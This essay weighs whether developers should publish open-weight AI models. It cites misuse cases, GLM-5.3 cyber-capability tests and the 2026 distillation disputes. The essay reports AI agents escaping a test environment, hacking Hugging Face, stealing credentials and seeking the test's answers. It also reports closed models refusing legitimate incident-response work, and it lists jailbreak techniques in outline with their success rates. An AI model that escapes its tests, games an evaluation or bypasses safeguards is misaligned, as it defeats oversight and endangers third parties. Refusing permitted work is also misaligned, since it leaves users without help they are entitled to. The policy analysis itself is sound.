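Once a model's weights are released, the means of correcting a mistake "are lost permanently", according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A group therefore has to take all its precautions before release, when it knows least about how others will use the model.

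The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the consequence for a different subject in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If people will know more later, an irreversible step needs a better justification than a positive expected value, because taking it throws away the chance to use that knowledge. Suppose that publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20%. The team could:

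- publish now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- spend 1 unit on tests that reveal the truth, and publish only if the model is safe: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7
- host the model now, and withdraw it after 2 units of harm if it proves dangerous: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Publishing now has a positive expected value but is the worst of the three options. The figures are invented, real tests are never perfect, and hosted access doesn't give users everything that weights do. Even so, the ranking changes only if the tests are very poor or waiting loses a great deal of value.

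A published model can become more capable after its release. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues studied techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and a little extra training. Most of the techniques improved results on the relevant benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in the original training's computing power would have, and they usually cost less than 1% as much as that training.

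GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in August 2026, is a more worrying example. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments. GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, had not fully exploited any of the browser flaws in ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 sometimes can. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have shown that it couldn't build such attacks, but not that a few months of further training on the same base could produce a model that can. Outsiders would need Z.ai's skill and a lot of computing power to repeat this, but some governments and companies have both.

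Before releasing a model, a group should test what others could make of it with reasonable effort, and leave a margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Those techniques could make the model more dangerous after release, but it could also become less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can exploit. Whether the model becomes more or less dangerous overall depends on which happens faster, and the group can no longer do much to affect either.

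### The record of harm from open models

#### WormGPT

In July 2023, Daniel Kelley's *WormGPT*, written for the email-security company SlashNext, described a chatbot advertised to criminals on a hacking forum. The seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy had helped found. Kelley asked the chatbot for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice and found the result unsettlingly persuasive.

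There is good evidence that people sold the service, but much less that it hurt anyone. Kelley named no victims, the claim about GPT-J came from the seller's side, and SlashNext sells protection against this kind of email. The seller closed the service within weeks. According to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* (2023), the seller wrote in the closing message that anyone could get equal or better results by tricking ChatGPT into ignoring its rules.

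Safeguards on GPT-J would probably not have prevented much. Its lack of refusal training made the seller's job easier, but a fraudster could have gotten the email Kelley requested by giving ChatGPT a cover story. Cato Networks, another security company, found in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025) that a later chatbot with the same name ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions that got around its safeguards. The sellers of WormGPT were complicit in any crimes their customers committed. EleutherAI had no criminal purpose and made only a small, replaceable contribution, so it is hard to blame for much.

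#### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has the best figures on AI-generated images of abuse. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*). If the charity counted both years in the same way, still images fell by about a third, so most of the change was a move to video. The IWF placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme category (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026).

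These counts show that the harm is real, but they measure it poorly. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that they depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They also don't show which model made each video. The foundation notes that open-source video models became much more available in 2025, which fits the timing and offenders' known preference for modified open image generators.

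Offenders who have an image generator's weights can fine-tune it on photographs of real child abuse with nobody watching. The Internet Watch Foundation says this victimises the children in the photographs again. Keeping the model behind a guarded service would have prevented much of this harm, because a provider can block such requests and report the user. Refusals trained into the published weights would have prevented less, since offenders could remove them.

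The developers of the early image models also failed to check their training images against existing lists of known abuse material, which would have been fairly easy. David Thiel of Stanford University found more than 3,000 suspected entries of abuse material in LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). Developers could have removed some of them by running the check. It would not have stopped later fine-tuning, but a developer that skipped it can't put all the blame on the people who misused its model.

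#### GLM-5.3

In the third case, the evidence of danger comes from tests rather than recorded crimes. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported Anthropic's own tests of the model and concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it profits if customers and governments think open models are dangerous.

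Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in the spring. In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working attack. The model ran for eight hours at a cost of $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on the task.

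Anthropic then tried to get malicious requests past the safeguards.

| Technique | How often GLM-5.3 went along with it | Does it require the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Never | No |
| Claiming to run an authorised security exercise | 64% | No |
| Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Not necessarily, but anyone with the weights can do it |
| "Abliteration", editing the weights to weaken refusals | 100% | Yes |

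Several other developers had published abliterated versions within days of the launch, so a criminal wouldn't have to do the editing. Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly reflects what an outsider faces, but the attacks were simple, and earlier tests found that skilled attackers often get past the safeguards of closed models.

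Other testers support Anthropic's assessment of the model's ability. Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 was either less far behind the models an ordinary criminal could already use or ahead of them.

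Results from the security firm Irregular, which has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, were a little less alarming. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar assessment. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, which suggests a high score can overstate how well a model handles a new problem.

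Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. At the launch, it had argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the partners of a few closed companies. Those benefits to defenders are real, and Anthropic accepts them. The Standard says Z.ai also promised request screening, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks, and planned to keep the most sensitive functions for verified users. It delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then published them under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files.

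Z.ai foresaw the danger. It published the hacking scores itself, compared them with those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, and delayed the release because of the risk. It also knew of a less restrictive precaution than keeping the model to itself, since it had already planned a service for verified users. But screening and monitoring cover only people who use Z.ai's service, and the test results suggest that the refusals Z.ai trained into the weights add little protection. If someone uses GLM-5.3 to build an attack that no earlier open model could have built, that person will be guilty of the crime, and Z.ai will share responsibility for making it easy. The developers who published abliterated copies will arguably deserve more blame than Z.ai, since they removed a protection on purpose.

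A version with safeguards would have stopped some of these attackers, and others would have used weaker open models instead. No one knows how many would fall into each group, because all the evidence described here comes from controlled tests.

### Harm from closed models

Closed models with safeguards also have a substantial record of misuse, and their misuse for hacking is better documented than that of open models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company said that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests, and much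 the same story later worked on GLM-5.3.

Some closed services have had weak safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. That category is much broader than the criminal material the IWF counts, so the figures aren't comparable with the IWF's. But the estimate does show that a company can keep its weights private and still let its users do harm on a large scale.

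In other cases there was no malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions similar incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI can't defend itself by blaming an intervening wrongdoer, because it was running the agents itself. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. Hugging Face's questions about the incident had triggered closed models' security filters, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

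Despite these failures, closed models are still safer than open ones because their developers can respond to misuse. When Anthropic discovered the spying campaign, it banned the accounts and warned the targets, and xAI restricted Grok after people complained. Z.ai can do neither when people run GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

### What a lack of recorded harm shows

Supporters of open weights often point out that nobody has traced a catastrophe to an open model. This evidence is strongest for weak models that millions of people have used for years. If GPT-J could have helped ordinary criminals do something terrible, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

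It is much weaker for a recent model. Suppose that GLM-5.3 gave criminals a 30% chance each month of a serious attack they couldn't otherwise have managed. The chance of three months without one would be

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

so the quiet autumn after its release would be unsurprising even if the model were very dangerous. Attackers also need time to learn a new tool, and victims may take months to discover a break-in.

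Investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, either. If they can trace one in five attacks that used an open model, then five such attacks would all go untraced about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Only companies that host their models have logs. Anthropic's logs allowed it to describe the spying campaign in detail, although it also decides which incidents to publish. Comparing the two lists of known incidents will therefore tend to make open models look safer than they are, at least for crimes like hacking. The bias is smaller for abuse imagery, because analysts can find and count the images themselves.

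## Reasons that could justify releasing a model outside the original safeguards

A group that expects some people to misuse its model may still be right to publish it, if the release does enough good. The best-known recent list of benefits is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026. The letter followed the debut of Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day. Microsoft's copy now lists more than 200, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

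The letter's signatories argue that open weights let outside researchers find flaws, prevent a few companies from controlling AI, help people defend their systems against hackers, and let customers avoid depending on one provider. Many signatories would also profit from open weights, because they sell chips, rent out computers or host open models. OpenAI could sign while keeping its best models closed, because the letter asks the government not to restrict open weights and doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

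A good argument against a ban on releases does not by itself justify a particular release. A ban could be a mistake because it would stop many harmless releases, even if some releases would be wrong. A group that wants to publish a model therefore needs reasons that apply to that model.

### Independent safety research

In 2021 EleutherAI explained, in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, why it was building an open model like GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI offered only through an API. Its argument runs like this:

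1. Some important safety research needs large trained models, and part of it needs the weights themselves.
2. Researchers without much money can't get such models unless somebody publishes one.
3. GPT-3 has existed for a while without causing a catastrophe, so models of that size are safe enough to study in the open.
4. It is better to do this research before models become truly dangerous.

Interpretability research needs the weights most, because it tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal numbers. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told US senators that withholding GPT-3 had hindered research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

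Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from research that nobody could have done through an ordinary API. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of small open models to compute strings of odd characters that made the models answer dangerous requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, so research on open models exposed a weakness in closed products. David Thiel could likewise find suspected abuse images in LAION-5B only because the dataset was public. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

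The main difficulty is that the models most worth studying are often the most dangerous to publish. EleutherAI could cite GPT-3's harmless record because the model was already in use, but a group with a new frontier model has no such record. EleutherAI accepted this limit. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. The largest model in its GPT series had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Using EleutherAI's essay to defend publishing a frontier model in 2026 therefore means applying it to a case that EleutherAI excluded.

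Supporters can reply that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, as they did for Zou and colleagues, but this is true of only some lessons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment by finding an unknown flaw in another company's software. A model of GPT-J's ability couldn't do that, so researchers can't use one to study how to prevent it.

### Control by a few companies

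Two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the German non-profit LAION, which had built the LAION-5B dataset, called for an open equivalent. *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the European Union, the United States, Britain and other countries to build a shared research facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would answer to democratically elected institutions and have at least 100,000 AI chips. Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, compares this with JUWELS, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, which had about 4,000.

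The petition warned that universities, public agencies and nations were coming to depend on a few companies with little public accountability. Christoph Schuhmann told Hahn it would be risky for the world's population to rely on opaque products from a few corporations through a single API. The case for publishing weights also depends on the claims that private weights do much to keep control with those companies and that publishing weights would spread that control.

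Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a company that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the frontier's governor, even with good intentions. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the July letter. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, goes further and accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain regulations that only it could easily meet. Konwinski's point does not depend on Sacks being right about Anthropic's motives, since a sincere company can also end up with too much power.

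There is some evidence that open weights weaken the companies' hold on their customers, who are harder to overcharge if they can leave. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models, and that its coding costs fell by 90%.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, doubts that this shifts power. She argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that even open-source AI needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and doesn't challenge the companies that control them. The list of signatories to the July letter supports her argument. When a business replaces a closed model with an open one, it often pays Microsoft or Amazon for the computers and, indirectly, Nvidia for the chips. Artzi points out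 that Nvidia gains if many customers too small to design their own chips train and run models.

*Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) raises a different objection. It distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and giving people a say in how it is governed. Publishing a model's weights clearly helps with use and development. It does much less to give people a say, because the developer alone decides whether to publish them.

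Supporters of open weights can reply to Whittaker that they can be useful without ending every kind of concentration. Cheaper models and a choice of supplier are worth having even if Nvidia still sells the chips. But this benefit is smaller than the one LAION promised, and it may not last, because training is expensive and somebody has to pay for each new open model. Artzi notes that if the accusations of distillation are true, open developers have been relying on work that closed companies paid for.

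### Tools for defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face needed an AI model to investigate a break-in and found that leading closed models would not do the work. Hugging Face did not know at first that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

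Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several of the company's computer clusters. Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, detected them. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

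Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with closed models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials or attack data left the company. In hours rather than days, its staff had a timeline of the attack, a record of which credentials the intruders had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

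Hugging Face's complaint was about access to the closed models, not their skill. The filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, because both send the same code. A provider can partly solve this by checking who is asking, but the checks weren't in place when Hugging Face needed them. OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the incident. The security firm PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's verification programme for security work covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and that security teams reported refusals even on models with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, which many companies would find unacceptable when the data include working passwords.

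People have drawn different lessons from the case. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, says that defenders need the same abilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to put those abilities "in everyone's hands" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Sacks concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, stating that the incident was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. That is the better reading, because the incident shows that filters stopped a legitimate user but doesn't show how many attackers they stop.

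Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the most serious objection in his reply to the July letter. In the reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, he questioned the assumption that giving everyone a capability helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells guarded access, which competes with open weights, but the example doesn't depend on trusting the company.

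The argument that release helps defenders is fairly good for hacking, at least where somebody maintains the software, but very poor for biological weapons. A software company that finds a flaw can often send a repair to millions of machines within days, whereas nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. A group that publishes a general-purpose model releases both its hacking and its biological abilities, unless it has managed to remove one. It can't justify the biological risk by pointing to the model's benefits for network security.

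### Access that nobody can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company complied by disabling both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

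The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could do the same. It was losing business and had a strong reason to play the problem down, but the government did not publish evidence to settle the matter. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable back on 1 July.

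People who build their work around a hosted model can lose access if the host withdraws it or is ordered to, but nobody can withdraw a copy of the weights on their own machines. This argument doesn't depend on the government having been wrong in this case. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the suspension showed that Washington had found a "kill switch" for American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day.

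But sometimes a kill switch is needed. If the method for getting around Fable's safeguards had been as dangerous as officials feared, they could have used one to stop most of the harm within hours, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. Open weights give a hospital a model that nobody can take away, but they also let the criminals who attack hospitals keep theirs.

Better rules for shutting off a model would help American customers but do less for users abroad. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A hospital in Brazil has no vote in the United States and couldn't expect an American process to put its interests first. With open weights, it could keep running its own copy of the model even if the hosted service were blocked.

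Even so, most hospitals would have to rent servers from a cloud company to run a model like Kimi K3, and a government can give orders to cloud companies too.

### Whether something short of release would do

Each of these arguments identifies something people need. A group that wants to publish a model then has to show that people couldn't meet that need in a less dangerous way.

| Reason | What people need | Ways to provide it without a new public release | Where these fall short |
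|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | To examine and alter the weights, and publish the results | Secure access for vetted researchers; older open models | A company may exclude its critics; some behaviour appears only in the newest models |
| Concentration of power | A choice of suppliers and a say in decisions | A public facility; older open models | Governments may not pay for one, and could misuse it |
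| Defence | A model that will handle attack code immediately | Vetting before an emergency; older open models | Small organisations may not get through the vetting; hosted services receive sensitive data |
| Lasting access | Something to fall back on if a service stops | Several providers; older open models | One government may control all the providers; older models fall behind |

Researchers can often work with a model's weights without a public release. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that serious auditors need to see inside a model, and described ways to allow this without letting the weights leak, such as having auditors work at the developer's premises. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its agents had behaved in the July incident. The company chooses who gets access under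 such arrangements, which is their weakness, but having an independent body choose instead would answer most of this objection.

LAION's proposed facility would address concentration of power more directly than publishing weights alone, because elected institutions would oversee it. LAION petitioned for open models, but also for laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous germs, where experts would carry out high-risk work. It therefore accepted that some research shouldn't happen in the open. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) makes a similar case for "public AI", which governments or other public bodies would fund and run, perhaps as a public option alongside private services. Neither idea helps a group that has to decide about a model this month. LAION's petition collected 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records that the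 organisers never submitted it.

The Hugging Face case offers only limited support for releasing new models, because GLM-5.2 was already public. Sorting through a log requires patience and a willingness to read attack code, but probably not the best hacking ability available. The case shows that having access to a capable open model is valuable, but not that defenders would be safer if somebody published a model much better at breaking into networks.

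The R Street Institute reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open-weight models to find software flaws comparable to those found by Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted. R Street argues from this that restricting a model doesn't contain its abilities. But if older models can produce similar results, defenders also have less need for a new release, because they can use the models they already have.

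The table relies heavily on older open models, which exist only because somebody published them. GLM-5.2 was about a month old when Hugging Face used it. If every developer had assumed that older models were enough, the best one available might have been too weak. This is a fair objection to refusing all releases, but developers can address it by publishing later. A model that is too dangerous to release in July may be a reasonable fallback the next year, after defenders have made repairs. People who need lasting access in an emergency would lose fairly little from the delay, though researchers who study the newest behaviour would lose more.

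### Whether the benefit is large enough

Suppose that publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit and 5 of expected harm, while vetted access would bring 8 units of benefit and 1 of harm. Then:

- publishing: 10 − 5 = 5
- vetted access: 8 − 1 = 7

Publishing does more good than harm, but it is still the wrong choice because it adds only 2 units of benefit over vetted access, along with 4 units of harm. If so few people passed the vetting that vetted access brought only 3 units of benefit, its net value would fall to 2 and publishing would be better. The numbers are invented, but they show why a group can't justify a release just by listing good uses. It has to estimate how much of that good would be lost under the best alternative. A release may serve all four purposes, and the group can add up the benefits if it counts only those that existing models and limited access don't already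 provide.

EleutherAI's releases do well on this test. GPT-J gave researchers weights they couldn't get from OpenAI, and ChatGPT would provide most of what WormGPT, the best-known misuse of GPT-J, needed. LAION's plan for an open GPT-4 is less clearly justified. It would have served far more users, but nobody in March 2023 knew what people could do with such a model once they had removed its safeguards. The case for publishing GLM-5.3 was weaker still. Defenders already had GLM-5.2 for work like Hugging Face's, and GLM-5.3's main new capability in this area was that it could sometimes build a complete attack.

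EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the damage. It thought that keeping the technology from them was futile because well-funded groups could build their own models, so it expected little harm from a release. That was a reasonable view of propaganda, where a government can outspend everyone else. The argument is weaker when a model lets a small group do something that used to take a team of experts, because such a group couldn't have built the model itself.

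People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, wants openness to be the default. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that governments should restrict a powerful open model only if the evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce at a lower cost. Otherwise, he fears, everyone will have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies, which he calls "digital feudalism".

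He argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have since undermined that claim, but his rule doesn't depend on it. The rule would allow restrictions once the evidence was good enough.

Amodei's position is closer to this than the argument over the letter suggests. He says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on large-scale distillation. Both measures would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, but he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, even though a ban would have protected Anthropic's sales.

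Amodei writes that people should test whether open models are riskier rather than decide in advance. Cybernews quotes his colleague Guillaume Princen as saying in November that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", which seems to decide the question without testing. Amodei's position is easier to defend because a weak open model can be much safer than a powerful closed one, even though the lack of service safeguards is a disadvantage of every open model.

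Brooks would accept a requirement for outside evaluations before release, so he and Amodei agree on more than their allies do. The decision is harder when the tests leave real doubt. Brooks would then lean towards publishing, and he compares AI with electricity and groceries, which nobody would restrict without specific evidence of harm. That default is sensible for a model whose worst likely effects are fraud and spam, because people can recover from those while they learn more, but it is a bad one for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

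## Whether it matters how the model was copied

A group can have good reasons for releasing a model and still have lied to get it. American companies and officials often pair the complaint that Chinese AI developers stole abilities from American companies with the complaint that the resulting models lack safeguards, but either can be true when the other is false.

### Two separate wrongs

A group that copies a model can wrong the original developer by deceiving it, breaking terms of use the group accepted, or stealing the weights. It can also wrong the public by releasing a powerful model without adequate safeguards. People may later suffer fraud or hacking as a result, and most of them have never dealt with the group or the developer.

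A team could use its own code, data and chips to train a model as good at hacking as the best closed model. It could tell the closed model's developer what it was doing, lie to nobody, and then publish the weights without any refusal training. The developer would lose a commercial advantage, but it has no right to be the only company with such a model. People whose networks were attacked using the released model would have a much stronger complaint.

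A team might open hundreds of accounts under false names and train its own model on a closed model's answers, which the closed model's terms of use forbid. If the team keeps the new model's weights secure and offers it only through a service with strict filters, identity checks and monitoring, it has cheated the developer, but the public is about as safe as before.

A developer's permission removes only the wrong done to the developer. If Anthropic sold Moonshot a licence to train on Claude's answers, Moonshot would no longer wrong Anthropic by using them, but Kimi K3 would be just as useful to a criminal. Conversely, excellent safeguards don't make up for breaking a contract with the developer.

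Copying a model deceptively and releasing it unsafely are different wrongs, but they can be connected. Identity checks and regional limits are among the safeguards on a developer's service, so a group that uses fake accounts to get around them also defeats part of the developer's safety work. A group that copies in secret can't easily consult the developer before a release. Outsiders also have less reason to believe a group's safety claims if it has lied to a supplier. These are reasons to examine such a release more closely, but they don't show that the model is dangerous.

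### The distillation dispute of 2026

Suspicions about Chinese developers go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, made a much more detailed accusation. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts went through resellers. Some headlines grouped the three companies together, but Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total.

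Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. It said that in Moonshot's case this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is specific and would be hard to explain innocently, but most of it is in the private records of Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. None of the three had responded when TechInformed covered the story.

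In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. In a letter to two US senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, it alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. Anthropic wanted the government's help, but existing export controls didn't cover this kind of distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

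#### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, citing government information that outsiders couldn't check. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several routes to American models to avoid detection, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the US government also threatened sanctions.

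Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the US accusations against Moonshot "political" or "reckless". They complained that officials had not justified the claim, and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point bears on whether distillation is theft, not on whether Moonshot did it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Brockman was cautious even though OpenAI competes with Moonshot and could have gained from saying yes.

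Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so copying Fable would have meant training a new frontier model in 15 days. (News reports put K3's launch a day or two later.) Nobody could train one that quickly, so K3 can't have got most of its capabilities from Fable's answers.

But they could have shaped the last stage of its training. Anthropic later said that Alibaba's campaign had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a company could collect

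3 million × 15 = 45 million exchanges

in the time Xian allowed, over thirteen times the number Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February. It would still need time to train on them. Xian also left out the few days in June when Fable was on sale before the US government's order, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for months.

Some of the evidence came from K3's own answers. Users shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis finding that it did so in a significant share of its answers. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude. But such text is common on the internet, so this doesn't show how Moonshot got it. Given what Anthropic alleged in September, some answers from Moonshot's service may instead have come directly from Claude.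 Anyone with enough hardware could rule that out by running the same questions through the published weights.

K3's uneven performance is weaker evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 is well behind the best models in both mathematics and hacking, which could be a sign of distillation. The gaps could also reflect what Moonshot chose to train it on. According to thezvi, distillation from Claude clearly played a part but was "clearly nothing close to the whole story", since K3's great size explains many of its gains.

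Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained on some of Claude's answers.

#### September and after

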